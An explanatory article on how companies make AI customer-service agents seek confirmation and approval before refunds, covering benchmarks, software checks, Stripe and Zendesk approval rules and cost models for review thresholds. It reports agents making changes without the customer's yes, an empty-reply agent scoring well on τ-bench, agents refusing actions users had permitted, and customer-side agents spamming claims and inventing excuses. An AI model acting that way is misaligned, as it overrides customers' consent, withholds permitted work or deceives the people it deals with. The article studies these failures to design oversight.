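
The last row is easy to get wrong. The customer asked for the return 20 days after buying the headphones, and posting and inspecting them takes time. If the agent repeats its original check using today's date, it may refuse a refund the shop already owes.

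The timing of the check matters too. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change between the check and the action, checking first was no safer than not checking. A single database can close this gap by checking and writing in one operation, but a shop can't do this with an outside payment processor. Checking immediately before payment at least shortens the gap from hours to a moment.

The shop can also prevent some changes by reserving the $240 while the reviewer decides, so that no representative or other agent can refund any of it. Peng and Wu compared rechecking alone with reserving the money, in a test where one transfer waited for approval while the system handled 16 unrelated transfers and one that competed for the same budget. With a recheck alone, the competing transfer used up the budget and the approved one failed. With a reservation, the approved transfer went through, the system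 refused the competitor at once, and the unrelated transfers weren't delayed. A reservation can't stop the customer from changing her mind or calling her bank, so the shop still needs the recheck. It also has to release the reservation when the request expires, or the representative who takes over the case won't be able to refund her.

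## What ensures that an agent asks before it acts?

An approval checkpoint protects a company only if the agent stops there every time. The company can require the agent to stop in three ways. It can write the rule into the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. It can run software that checks each proposed action before it takes effect. Or it can set the rule in the system of record, such as the payments system for refunds, which then holds the refund until a person approves it, whatever the agent does.

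### A rule in the agent's instructions

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) observes that almost every toolkit for building agents treats a rule about asking first as a sentence in the instructions, the text the model reads before the conversation. The headphone shop might write that the agent must describe a refund and get the customer's approval before issuing it, and must ask a reviewer about any refund above $100. The model has access to all its tools throughout the conversation and decides for itself when the rule applies.

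The best-known test of agents working under such instructions is τ-bench ("tau-bench"), built by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. A second language model plays the customer and follows a hidden script, for example to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair. The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing a simulated company's database. The test has 115 retail tasks, covering returns, exchanges, cancellations and changes of address, and 50 airline tasks. Both the retail and airline policies require the agent to list the details of any change to the database and get an explicit "yes" before making it.

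Each script allows only one correct outcome. When the conversation ends, the test software passes or fails the agent by comparing the database with that outcome and searching the agent's replies for any facts the customer needed, such as the refund amount.

To measure consistency, Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent passes the same task in all of k attempts. If it passes c of n attempts, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. An agent that passes six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 75% but a pass^4 of only 15/70, or 21%.

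In 2024, the best model, GPT-4o, passed 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in retail, the chance of passing the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telephone support tasks in which the customer also has to act, for instance by turning off airplane mode. GPT-4.1 passed 34% of those.

Scores have risen a lot since then. *τ-Voice*, a spoken version of the test, reports that GPT-5 passed 85% of 278 tasks in text, while voice agents passed 31–51% even with clear audio. According to AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026), a page that collects published scores, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest retail score in August 2026, at 91.9%. In Sikaroudi's tests, published in October 2026, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 44 of the 50 airline tasks. Consistency still lags behind. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu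 and Hwang, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 passed 80% of retail tasks on average but only 60% in all four attempts.

Comparisons between years are only approximate. The simulated customers also make mistakes, and Barres and colleagues found critical ones in 12% of retail conversations. A third version of the benchmark, which Barres announced in March 2026, corrected some of the tasks.

An agent also has to find the rule before it can follow it, which is much easier for a shop with a two-page returns policy than for a company with hundreds of policy documents. Sierra has added a banking test in which the policy is spread over 698 documents. ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026) reports a success rate of 37.4% on that test for GPT-5.5 in May 2026.

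### A good score does not show that the agent asked

None of these scores directly measures whether the agent got the customer's confirmation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could issue a return without confirmation and still pass, because the database would look the same. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks, has a language model judge whether the agent followed the policy, but does not count that judgement in the score. In 24 of the 50 airline tasks, the right outcome is to refuse a forbidden change. An agent can get some credit by doing nothing. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a finding that an agent that gave empty replies scored 38% on τ-bench, more than GPT-4o.

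Sikaroudi counted unconfirmed changes separately. With cooperative simulated customers, Haiku 5.5 made every change directly after an explicit yes. Sikaroudi then used impatient ones, who objected to the first request for confirmation and said yes only if the agent asked again. An agent that asked twice could still complete every task. With the impatient customers, Haiku 5.5 made at least one unconfirmed change in 29 of 128 runs, and the older GPT-4.1 did so in 13 of 50.

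The benchmark did not penalize most of the unconfirmed changes. In the first set of Haiku runs with impatient customers, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full marks because the bookings ended up as the customers wanted, although they had never agreed to the changes the agent described. Sikaroudi tested only two models on airline tasks, but impatient customers are common in customer service.

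Models also seem to follow some rules from common sense rather than from the policy. When Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its retail score fell only from 61% to 57%. Its airline score, which depends on more arbitrary rules about baggage and fare classes, fell from 33% to 11%. A rule that refunds above $100 need a reviewer is similarly arbitrary. A model can't infer the threshold from common sense, so it has to read the policy and apply it.

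### The customer's yes and the company's permission

An agent that always asks the customer first can still issue a refund the company doesn't allow. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case from the τ²-bench retail tasks. The simulated customer had received two tablets and wanted to return the more expensive one, which cost $989.70, with the refund going to a Mastercard. The agent looked up the order and asked the customer to confirm a refund of that amount to the card, and the customer said yes.

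The customer had paid for the order with a gift card. The shop's policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's account. When the agent tried to issue the refund, a separate piece of software compared its destination with the order's payment history. The software blocked the refund and returned the reason to the model. The agent explained the rule, the customer reluctantly accepted the gift card, and the second attempt went through.

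In this case the agent had the customer's confirmation but not the company's authorisation. Asking the customer more carefully wouldn't have helped, since customers don't know the shop's refund rules and can't change them. A check that the payment method belonged to the customer would have passed, because the Mastercard was on the account. Only applying the refund rule to this order's payment record exposed the mistake.

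An agent can also have the company's authorisation but lack the customer's confirmation. For example, the shop's rules might allow a $240 refund for the headphones when the customer wants an exchange. A company therefore needs to enforce the two requirements separately, and shouldn't treat a reviewer's approval as the customer's confirmation.

The τ-bench retail and airline tasks test only part of how companies authorise actions. The written policy is the only source of permission, and an agent that can't proceed has to transfer the whole case to a person. There is no reviewer who can approve an individual refund and return the case to the agent. The scores therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent would wait at an approval checkpoint.

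### A check on each proposed action

The software that corrected the tablet refund is part of LedgerAgent, which adds two components to an ordinary agent. The first is a ledger, a structured record of everything the agent has successfully looked up. The model gets the ledger with every turn, so it doesn't have to search the conversation for an order's status. The second is a check that runs before every write action, with three possible results:

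- The action runs unchanged.
- The software removes the action and tells the model which rule it broke, so that the agent can correct it.
- The software refuses the action, for example when a customer wants to cancel a flight that the policy doesn't allow anyone to cancel.

The rules are ordinary code, written once for each type of business. Uddin and colleagues wrote 28 of them, including 12 for retail. One checks that the order belongs to the customer, and another checks that the shop has delivered it. The rules don't call a language model, so the same action and records always produce the same result.

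With LedgerAgent, three open-weight models became more consistent at retail tasks. Their pass^4, which measures success across all four attempts at a task, rose from 7–26% to 21–41%. In telecom, however, all three did worse on single attempts, with Kimi K2.5 falling from 90.8% to 76.5%. Almost all the remaining telecom failures occurred because the agent left out required actions, which a check on proposed actions can't correct.

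The ledger probably accounts for part of the improvement, because an agent that can find the right record makes fewer mistakes for the check to catch. In a fourth test area, online medical appointments, Uddin and colleagues used the ledger without any rules, and average scores still rose for all three models.

#### What the check needs to know

Kang and colleagues reviewed the 28 rules in τ²-bench's retail policy by hand and found none that software could verify from the proposed action alone. A proposed return, for example, contains an order number, the item numbers and a payment method. Thirteen rules depend on the conversation, 14 on an earlier lookup, and one on both.

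| Retail rule | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|
| The shop has delivered the order | Order record |
| The refund goes to the original payment method or an existing gift card | Order's payment history and customer's account |
| The customer has confirmed the order and the items to return | Conversation |
| The agent has verified the customer's identity, even if she gave her customer number | Conversation and customer database |

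Software can verify 14 of the airline policy's 43 rules from the action itself, because a booking request contains the whole reservation, including the passengers, cabins and payment methods. The return request doesn't include a price, so to enforce a $100 threshold, the check would first have to look up what the customer paid.

LedgerAgent checks actions against the records the agent has already looked up, but it doesn't check what the customer said. It could confirm that the shop delivered the headphones, but not that the customer agreed to return them. If a rule requires specific evidence that is missing, the check sends the action back. Under other rules, a missing record doesn't count as a violation, so the protection depends on how carefully the developer wrote each rule.

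Sikaroudi's Concordat withholds every tool that changes the database unless the customer's latest message contains a yes. With this restriction, neither model tested made an unconfirmed change, but that result was guaranteed because Sikaroudi used the same definition of a yes to restrict the tools and to count unconfirmed changes. The more useful finding is that the restriction had no statistically significant effect on task success.

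A word search is still a crude test of consent, since it would accept "yes, but not that one". Sikaroudi recommends a button for real use. For the headphones, the button could show the item, the amount and the card that will receive the refund.

#### A second model that follows the whole case

PolicyGuide uses a second language model to track both the conversation and the lookups. Before the agent is used, a model converts the written policy into a flowchart. Each time the customer writes, the second model reads the conversation and the lookup results, finds the first step in the flowchart that the agent hasn't completed, and tells the agent to do it. The second model accepts the customer's word about what she wants but requires a lookup to confirm that she qualifies for it.

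Kang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as both the agent and the second model. Average pass^4 over the three business areas rose from 0.42 to 0.62. Nearly all of the gain came from the airline tasks and the telecom tasks, where pass^4 rose from 0.19 to 0.61. In retail, pass^4 went from 0.596 to 0.614, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The areas differ because they contain different kinds of rules. In telecom troubleshooting, the agent must diagnose the fault, tell the customer what to do, and check that it worked, in that order. If the agent does these steps out of order, a check on the final action comes too late. In retail, almost all the conditions for a return can be met in any order, so a single check before the return can cover them.

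Guidance before each reply may still be useful in retail, because a check on the refund begins only when the agent proposes the refund. By then, the agent may have already promised the customer the money, as it did with the Mastercard.

In retail, the second model added about $0.34 to each conversation and increased the average duration from 35 to 194 seconds. It also makes mistakes, whereas LedgerAgent's coded rules can be incomplete but don't vary from one run to the next. When simulated customers made false claims about what they were entitled to, the agent made forbidden changes in 8.7% of attempts with PolicyGuide and 20% without it. Kang and colleagues warn against using PolicyGuide as the only control on high-stakes actions.

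#### Instructions compared with a check

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian provide the most direct comparison. They tested seven models in 144 simulated scenarios in human resources and computer infrastructure, such as paying an employee a bonus. In 120 scenarios, the agent should have stopped because it lacked a necessary detail, couldn't confirm the state of a system or had no authorisation. In the other 24, the user had supplied the missing detail or permission, so the agent should have acted.

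Each model worked under three conditions: with no rule about pausing, with the rule in its instructions, and with software that checked each action before it ran. The software used a separate language model to judge whether the user had given permission. That model read the conversation but not the agent's reasoning. The table gives the range across the seven models.

| Condition | Stopped when it should have | Acted when it had permission |
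|---|---|---|
| No rule | 51–80% | 25–92% |
| Rule in the instructions | 63–83% | 4–83% |
| Check in software | 88–91% | 75–92% |

Instructions made every model stop more often, but some models also became less willing to carry out actions the user had permitted. Without a rule, GPT-4o carried out 19 of the 24 permitted actions. With the rule in its instructions, it carried out one, because it kept asking for permission the user had already given. With the check, it carried out 22. Two Claude models also became more reluctant under instructions, while GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models improved on both measures.

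A company can't tell in advance which of these effects an instruction will have, so it should test the instruction again whenever it changes the model. The exact percentages are less reliable, because each of the 24 permitted scenarios changes the result by about four percentage points and newer models may behave differently. The software check's results for stopping may be slightly too low. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think that in many of its apparent misses, the agent declined without proposing any action, so the check had nothing to block.

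For customer service, the check would have to require approval from the shop's staff instead of the user. The user in the human resources scenarios is presumably a member of staff who can authorise a bonus, but a customer can't authorise a refund.

#### When the check has to wait for a person

A software check can also hold an action for a reviewer, as Fin's approval step does at a chosen point in a procedure. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check in CUGA, IBM's open-source agent. CUGA writes a short program to carry out each part of its task. Before the program runs, the software scans it for tools that an administrator has marked as sensitive. If it finds one, it pauses the agent until a person approves, so the pause doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

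The approval pause is one of five points where CUGA applies company rules. The other four are:

- blocking forbidden requests before the agent starts
- adding step-by-step procedures to its instructions
- adding guidance to the descriptions of its tools
- formatting its final answer.

Shlomov and colleagues report gains from the system as a whole. On 27 insurance customer-care tasks, success rates rose from 70–81% to 96–100%, depending on the model. On 26 back-office tasks, GPT-4.1 improved from 28.5% to 66.2%.

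These gains aren't evidence for the approval pause. Shlomov and colleagues used five policies in a more detailed test on the back-office tasks, and none involves approval. Two help the agent recognise questions that none of its tools can answer, and the other three cover unreliable tools, which tools to combine for complex questions, and when to calculate an average. The policies also target failures on the same 26 tasks, so the improvement on new work would probably be smaller. The approval pause appears only in a demonstration, where it stops the agent from deleting a database.

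Concordat has a similar step, which the model can request but only a person can decide. In Sikaroudi's example, a refund agent verifies the customer, proposes the refund and then has to wait for the decision. The software also enforces this order when developers change the agent. If someone adds an "instant refund" tool that skips the person's decision, Concordat rejects the new version before it runs and lists the missing steps.

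All these checks cover only actions that pass through the software where the company installed them. A representative who issues a refund from the payments dashboard, or an agent from another vendor, needs a separate control.

### A rule in the payments system

An approval rule in the payments system applies to requests from any software that uses the system. Stripe, for example, lets a company require approval for refunds, subscription cancellations and several other actions. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* explains how these rules work.

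Stripe first has to identify a request as coming from an agent. Software identifies itself to Stripe with a key, a secret code that determines what the software may do. According to Stripe's *API keys*, a company that creates a key with limited permissions can tag it as belonging to an AI agent. The tag doesn't change the key's permissions, but it makes the agent's sensitive actions subject to approval rules. Stripe recommends a tagged key for any agent that has access to an account.

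By default, an agent with a tagged key needs approval to issue a refund, cancel a subscription, convert currency, or send money out of the account through a payment, transfer or payout. Stripe gives no minimum amount for these default rules, so they seem to cover even a $5 refund. A company can change or delete the rules. Stripe's guide to keys also includes changes to account settings among the defaults, but its guide to approvals doesn't. An administrator should therefore check which rules are active.

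For the $240 headphones, the process would go as follows:

1. The agent asks Stripe to refund $240.
2. Stripe doesn't issue the refund. It returns an error code meaning that approval is required and opens a request for the reviewers.
3. The agent's software can add a justification, such as the order number and the result of the inspection.
4. A reviewer approves or denies the request on Stripe's website or in its mobile app.
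5. After an approval, Stripe completes the refund itself. After a denial, it discards the request and nothing changes. If nobody approves the request within 14 days, it expires.

Stripe completes the approved request itself, so the model can't change the refund amount after approval. However, the agent's software has to recognise the error code as a pause. If it treats the code as an ordinary failure, the agent may try again or tell the customer that the refund didn't work. Stripe also reports approval and completion as separate events, so the agent can wait for completion before it writes to the customer.

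#### Choosing when the rule applies

A company can narrow the rule with three kinds of condition. An amount condition requires approval only above a threshold, such as $100. An actor condition applies the rule to agents, staff or both. A rate condition takes effect when requests exceed a set number in a given period, which would help if a faulty agent started issuing dozens of small refunds. Only one active rule can apply to a given action, so a company that wants both a $100 threshold and an hourly limit has to join them with "or" in a single rule. The company can also block an action outright instead of sending it for approval.

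The company chooses reviewers by name or by role. Nobody can approve their own request, so the payments system enforces segregation of duties. Stripe treats an agent's key as separate from the account administrator, so even a business with one employee can require approval for its agent's refunds. Only reviewers chosen by name receive an email about a new request. If the company assigns the rule to everyone with the "Support specialist" role, someone has to remember to check the queue.

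Fourteen days is a long time to wait for a refund, so the shop needs its own, much shorter deadline for reviewers, like the time limit that Fin requires.

#### What the payments system doesn't know

Stripe's conditions cover the amount, who made the request and how many requests came before it, but not the shop's return policy. Stripe can't use them to check whether the headphones have arrived, whether the 30-day window was open when the customer wrote, or whether she said yes. It also has no control over store credit in another system or a reply sent from the helpdesk.

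The reviewer can make up for some of this, but only if she has the right information. A request that shows only $240 and a customer's name gives her little to judge. The justification helps, but it comes from the agent she is checking. The shop might therefore have ordinary software copy the delivery date and inspection result from the original records into the request.

Stripe's documentation describes how the company designed these rules, but not how often they prevent a wrong refund. None of the experiments above tested a rule in a payments system.

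### Which mistakes each layer can catch

Instructions can mention every rule the shop has, but nothing stops the action if the model overlooks one. For the headphones, the other two layers would catch different mistakes:

| Mistake | Check in software | Stripe's approval rules |
|---|---|---|
| The customer hasn't agreed to the refund | Caught if the check covers the conversation | Not caught |
| The headphones haven't arrived | Caught if the check requires a record of their arrival | Not caught, unless the reviewer notices |
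| No reviewer has approved a refund above $100 | Caught if the refund passes through this software | Caught for every request the rule covers |
| The agent issues 50 refunds in an hour | Caught only if the software counts across conversations | Caught by a rate condition |
| The reply promises a refund that nobody has approved | Caught only if the software also checks messages | Not caught |

A software check that can read the conversation and the order records should therefore confirm that the customer said yes and that the refund follows the return policy. The payments system is the safest place to require a reviewer's approval, because the requirement still applies if the shop replaces its agent or adds a second one, provided that each agent has a tagged key. If the software check also holds refunds for approval, the shop should connect it to the payments system so that a reviewer doesn't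 have to approve the same $240 refund twice.

Instructions still matter because they tell the agent what to do after a check stops it. In Sikaroudi's tests with Haiku 5.5, the restricted agent failed 13 runs that the unrestricted agent passed. In 11 of them, it gave up and transferred the impatient customer to a person. Sikaroudi then added three sentences to the instructions, telling the agent to explain that it needs a clear yes, describe the change again and ask once more. In the next test, which used GPT-4.1, the restricted agent transferred 7 of 50 customers, compared with 11 for the unrestricted one. Because the model also changed, the new sentences may not account for all of the improvement.

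## Which actions run without approval?

A company that can make its agent stop before any action still has to decide which actions should require approval. Reviewing a $5 refund could cost more than the refund, but an agent that never waits for approval may issue hundreds of wrong refunds before anyone notices.

Most designs fall in between. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common design in which software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a human reviewer. If a developer gives the agent a new tool and nobody classifies it, the tool's actions go to the reviewer.

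### How companies sort actions

OpenAI suggests rating each of the agent's tools as low, medium or high risk, based on whether the tool only reads data, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. Companies can also consider the agent's record, signs of fraud and whether the agent is about to refuse a customer's request.

The easiest rule to apply is to let the agent read data without approval but require approval for writes, which spares representatives from approving every lookup. But this rule treats adding a tag to a ticket the same as issuing a refund, and not every lookup is harmless. A finer classification fixes this, but someone has to maintain it.

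An amount limit is almost as simple, and it tracks the possible loss fairly closely. *Configure account rules*, a guide from the payment company Checkout.com, suggests requiring approval for refunds above a set amount to prevent abuse and accidental refunds. But the amount doesn't indicate how likely a refund is to be wrong, so some companies add other conditions. According to Paddle's *Test refund approvals on sandbox accounts*, the payments platform automatically approves refunds of up to $400 if the seller's account is approved and active, the refund is smaller than the seller's balance, and the customer didn't pay by bank or wire transfer.

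Requiring approval for every irreversible action would send nearly every refund to a reviewer, because money sent to a card is harder to recover than a store credit that staff can cancel. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent asks a person if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost is above the agent's spending limit. Under this rule, a $5 refund needs approval whatever the spending limit is, as long as refunds count as irreversible. A company that wants small refunds to run without approval has to accept that it won't recover some of the mistaken ones.

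The agent's record on an action shows how it performs on the company's own cases, which a general benchmark can't. Payments executives interviewed in PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* want evidence that a system can handle a type of decision before they give it more authority. But a good record on ordinary returns is weak evidence of how the agent will handle unusual ones, and the record may no longer apply after the company changes the model or its returns policy.

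The same executives refer payments to staff when the activity is unfamiliar or the information conflicts. Such signs can catch a $60 claim for a "lost" parcel that the customer signed for, which an amount limit would miss. They also flag honest customers, and an agent may turn a weak sign into a fixed rule. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of how agents misuse remembered information, includes a forum claim that customers who return more than 15% of their purchases are always after free items if they ask for a refund without sending the goods back. An agent that remembers this may start refusing all such customers. It is therefore better to send requests with signs of fraud to a reviewer than to refuse them automatically.

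An amount limit never catches a wrongful refusal. Yet refusals may be where customers care most about having a human decide. The consultancy Bain & Company, in *When Bots Say No, Customers Don’t Let Go* (2025), argues that in complex cases a machine's answer often feels hollow. But many refusals are obvious. If a customer wants to return two-year-old headphones under a 30-day policy just because she no longer likes them, a reviewer can only repeat the rule, and she waits longer to hear it.

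### Pre-approved actions in Zendesk

Zendesk, a helpdesk software company, sells an assistant for customer-service representatives called auto assist. It reads the ticket, follows the client company's written procedure for that kind of request, and suggests replies and actions. When the representative approves an action, such as refunding all or part of a Shopify order, auto assist carries it out.

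At first, every action in auto assist needed a representative's approval. On February 24, 2026, Zendesk (2026) announced that administrators could mark some actions as pre-approved, and it finished rolling out the feature two days later. Auto assist runs pre-approved actions without suggesting them to the representative first, but it still records them in the ticket so the representative can see what happened.

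Zendesk administrators choose between two settings, "Agent-approved" and "Pre-approved". "Agent" here means the human representative, so an "agent-approved" refund is one that a person, not an AI agent, has approved.

Administrators can pre-approve custom actions, which a company connects to its own systems, and action flows, Zendesk's version of fixed flows. They can't pre-approve built-in actions such as the Shopify refund, though a company could pre-approve a refund action that it built itself. If an administrator gives the same action both settings within one procedure, Zendesk requires the representative's approval. Different procedures can apparently treat the same action differently, so checking whether refunds can run without approval means looking at every procedure that includes them.

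Zendesk recommends pre-approving actions that look up information, such as a parcel's shipping status, and any action in a procedure that representatives nearly always accept. It also says that representatives should still approve actions that write data, such as refunds. These recommendations conflict when representatives accept almost every refund. Following the specific advice about refunds is safer, partly because of a warning Zendesk gives about the feature.

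Zendesk warns that pre-approved actions may run earlier or later than the procedure specifies, and may run before their conditions are met. Suppose a procedure checks the delivery date, then the condition of the headphones, and then issues a refund. If the customer opens with "I want my $240 back", auto assist might issue the refund before making either check. This can pay a customer who doesn't qualify, whereas a lookup run out of order does little harm.

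A company that wants to pre-approve a write action should therefore put the conditions inside the action. For example, an action flow could check the delivery date and inspection result and continue only if both were acceptable, no matter how early auto assist started it. Approving a flow approves all its steps, so before marking it as pre-approved, an administrator should also check whether any step issues a refund or messages the customer.

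### When is a review worth its cost?

A simple calculation can set the approval threshold. Let p be the chance that a proposed refund is wrong and d the share of wrong refunds that a reviewer stops. Let L be the loss from a wrong refund and c the cost of one review, including the delay. On average, a review prevents a loss of p × d × L, so it pays when

p × d × L > c, or L > c / (p × d).

Suppose 2% of refunds are wrong, reviewers stop 70% of those, and a review costs $3, perhaps $2 for the reviewer's time and $1 for the customer's wait. If a wrong refund loses its full amount, review saves more than it costs for refunds above $3 / (0.02 × 0.70), or about $214. If reviewers stop only 30% of wrong refunds, the threshold rises to $500.

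These inputs are illustrative, and a company would have to measure its own. The table shows how much they matter when a review costs $3.

| Refunds that are wrong | Threshold if reviewers stop 70% | Threshold if reviewers stop 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $429 | $1,000 |
| 2% | $214 | $500 |
| 5% | $86 | $200 |

For the $240 headphones, a review prevents an average loss of $3.36 if reviewers stop 70% of mistakes, which just covers its cost. If they stop only 30%, it prevents $1.44, so fewer reviews are worth their cost. The agent still makes the same mistakes, though, so before raising the threshold to $500, the company should see whether it can improve the reviews, for instance by showing the delivery date next to the amount.

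Reviewers can also refuse valid refunds. If they refuse 1% of them and each mistake costs the shop $50 in complaints and lost business, every review costs another 49 cents on average. This raises the threshold from $214 to $249, so the headphones no longer need approval.

The same calculation works for refusals, with L as the cost of a wrongful refusal instead of the price of the goods. Suppose that cost is $100 in dispute fees and lost future sales, 5% of the agent's refusals are wrong, and reviewers correct 70% of those. A review then saves $3.50 on average and costs $3, even if the customer only wanted $20 back. With these figures, the shop should review every refusal, except in obvious cases where mistakes are much rarer.

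### Many small refunds

A $5,000 total alone is no reason to review a hundred $50 refunds, since each is far below the $214 threshold. At the rates above, two would be wrong and the shop would lose $100. Reviewing all hundred would cost $300 and prevent $70 of that loss.

Reviewing a small refund is more valuable when the agent's mistakes have a common cause. If someone enters the wrong end date for a clearance sale, the agent may misjudge hundreds of items in the same way. *MemEvoBench* includes another possible cause, in which an agent remembers some small refunds as saving money and starts treating them as always worth paying. A review that uncovers such a fault also prevents the later losses, so it is worth far more than the $50 refund under review.

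*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) builds this into a cost model. Let a be the share of actions that run without review, c the cost of a review, and h the expected harm from an unreviewed action before mistakes spread. The number β measures how strongly mistakes carry over into later actions that nobody reviews either. The average cost per action is then

(1 − a) × c + a × h × (1 + βa).

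If mistakes don't spread, β is zero and the cheapest policy is to review every action when the harm, h, exceeds the cost of a review, c, and none when it doesn't. If mistakes do spread and h is below c, the cheapest share of actions to leave unreviewed is (c − h) / (2βh), as long as that is no more than 1. In one example, h is a third of c and the best share is 78%, so people should review about a fifth of the actions. The model assumes that reviews catch every mistake, and the exact share depends on β, which few companies could estimate. Still, it gives a good reason to review a random sample of small refunds instead of none.

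A cumulative limit caps the losses from a sudden fault. Mercury's *Navigating approvals*, a guide to business accounts, describes a daily maximum that a company can set for each employee. Once an employee's payments for the day, including pending ones, exceed the maximum, further payments need approval. A shop could set the same kind of limit for its agent. If the agent normally refunds about $2,000 a day without approval, a $3,000 limit would rarely delay refunds, and a fault would cost at most $3,000 a day before a person had to review further refunds. Stripe's rate condition works similarly but counts requests instead of dollars.

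The threshold should also apply to the total refunded on each order. Otherwise, three partial refunds of $80 could return the full $240 for the headphones without any of them reaching $214.

Customers may also learn where the threshold is. If refunds under $200 arrive at once and larger ones take a day, some people will claim $195. *When AI Decides*, a field experiment with refunds decided by AI, found signs of strategic behaviour among customers. Such behaviour would raise the error rate above 2% for claims just under the threshold. If 10% of $195 claims were false, reviewing one would save $13.65 on average, well above the $3 cost. Customers can work out the threshold from experience even if the shop keeps it private, so random reviews below it are probably a better defence than secrecy.

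### Claims from customers' own AI agents

Some customers now use their own AI agents to pursue refunds. In CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, a San Francisco business owner describes getting $250 back through returns she once would have found too much trouble. Meta says its agent, Muse, has more than 10 million users, and Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* reports that Muse can phone businesses for paying subscribers.

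It isn't clear how many refund claims already come from customers' AI agents. ConsumerAffairs reports that 35% of 1,000 US consumers surveyed by Capacity, which sells customer-service automation, had used an AI agent for a service request at least once. The survey also found that 58% said they would be more likely to push back on a refusal if they were using AI. Phone calls by AI agents are still a small share of the total but are growing quickly, according to newmoney's *Η νέα πραγματικότητα στην εξυπηρέτηση πελατών*, a Greek article based on Business Insider reporting.

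Many of these claims will be valid. When a customer finally asks for money she is owed, the shop's costs rise, but its agent is no more likely to be wrong. So contact from an AI agent is a poor sign of fraud by itself.

A customer's agent may keep pursuing an invalid claim. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published an experiment that asked six agents to recover £350 for a cancelled train after the 28-day claim period had ended. The user told them to try everything possible. According to TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund*, Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, while Claude Opus 5.5 sent eight in 12 weeks. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented reasons why the passenger couldn't complete the bank's identity checks. All six asked the bank to reverse the charge, sending it 152 messages in total.

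None of the agents recovered the money. The experiment ran each model only once, so its results can't be used to rank the models. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты 15 дней добивались возврата $465 за билет* (2026) adds that another AI model wrote the recipients' replies and that the software kept prompting the agents to continue. The agents may be less persistent in ordinary use.

The threshold formula covers only one attempt, but a shop's agent has to withstand repeated requests. If the agent wrongly grants an invalid claim 2% of the time and treats each attempt as new, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The shop can prevent this by recording each refusal in its order management system and treating later messages about the same purchase as the same claim, unless they contain new evidence.

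This also protects the reviewers. If each refusal needed approval, an agent like Grok could fill their queue by itself. In *Your Customers Just Got an AI Agent*, Birnbaum (2026) compares such volumes to a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a website with requests. He is an executive in customer-service software, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. A shop can easily reduce it by having a person review refusals once per claim instead of once per message.

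Companies disagree about whether to deal with these agents. CBS News reports that Amazon, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase have banned them from making transactions for customers. Birnbaum says Shopify, by contrast, is building a separate checkout for Muse. He argues against blocking agents and recommends that companies first find a way to verify whom an agent represents. Without that verification, an agent's "yes" is weak evidence that the customer agreed.

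### Raising the threshold over time

With this formula, more refunds can run without approval as the agent improves. If the share of wrong refunds falls from 2% to 1%, the threshold doubles from $214 to $429. With a fixed threshold, the company keeps paying for reviews that are no longer worthwhile. But a fixed threshold is easy to explain and audit, and it won't rise just because the agent happened to make few errors one month.

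Showing that an agent has improved takes many cases. A company would need roughly 300 refunds in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because an agent that is wrong 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting them all right. The refunds should be of the size in question, since $20 refunds may be much simpler than $400 ones, and someone has to check them carefully. Once the approval threshold rises, reviewers stop seeing the refunds below it, and the company learns nothing more about them unless it keeps reviewing a sample.

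A company should be able to reduce an agent's permissions as well as expand them. *Soei* (2026) proposes giving coding agents more independence on a type of task when test results reach a set standard, and withdrawing it automatically if later results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. A shop could similarly return to its original threshold whenever it changes the model, and raise it again only after new checks.

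Evidence about how likely an agent is to misuse its authority can be wrong, so *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) recommends a fixed ceiling on the authority an agent can earn, to limit the damage. Permissions that expire don't replace the ceiling, because an agent can earn them back by repeating the behaviour that earned them before.

A threshold that can rise to a fixed cap seems better than either a fixed threshold or one that can rise without limit. The shop might start at $200, raise the threshold based on checked refunds, and never go above $500. It could enforce the $500 cap in the payments system.

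### Does a high acceptance rate prove reliability?

Zendesk's advice relies on the acceptance rate, the share of suggested actions that representatives approve. If representatives reject only wrong refunds, the acceptance rate is 1 − (p × d), where p is the share of suggested refunds that are wrong and d is the share of those that representatives stop. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time has an acceptance rate of 98.6% if representatives stop 70% of its mistakes. An agent that is wrong 5.6% of the time has the same rate if they stop only 25%. If representatives approve everything without looking, the rate is 100%, however often the agent is wrong.

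Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, increasingly let it work without asking. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Users approved 93% of the agent's requests. These figures don't measure how many approved actions were right. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had partly moved from approving actions to supervising them. When a customer-service agent issues a pre-approved refund, there may be nobody watching who could stop it.

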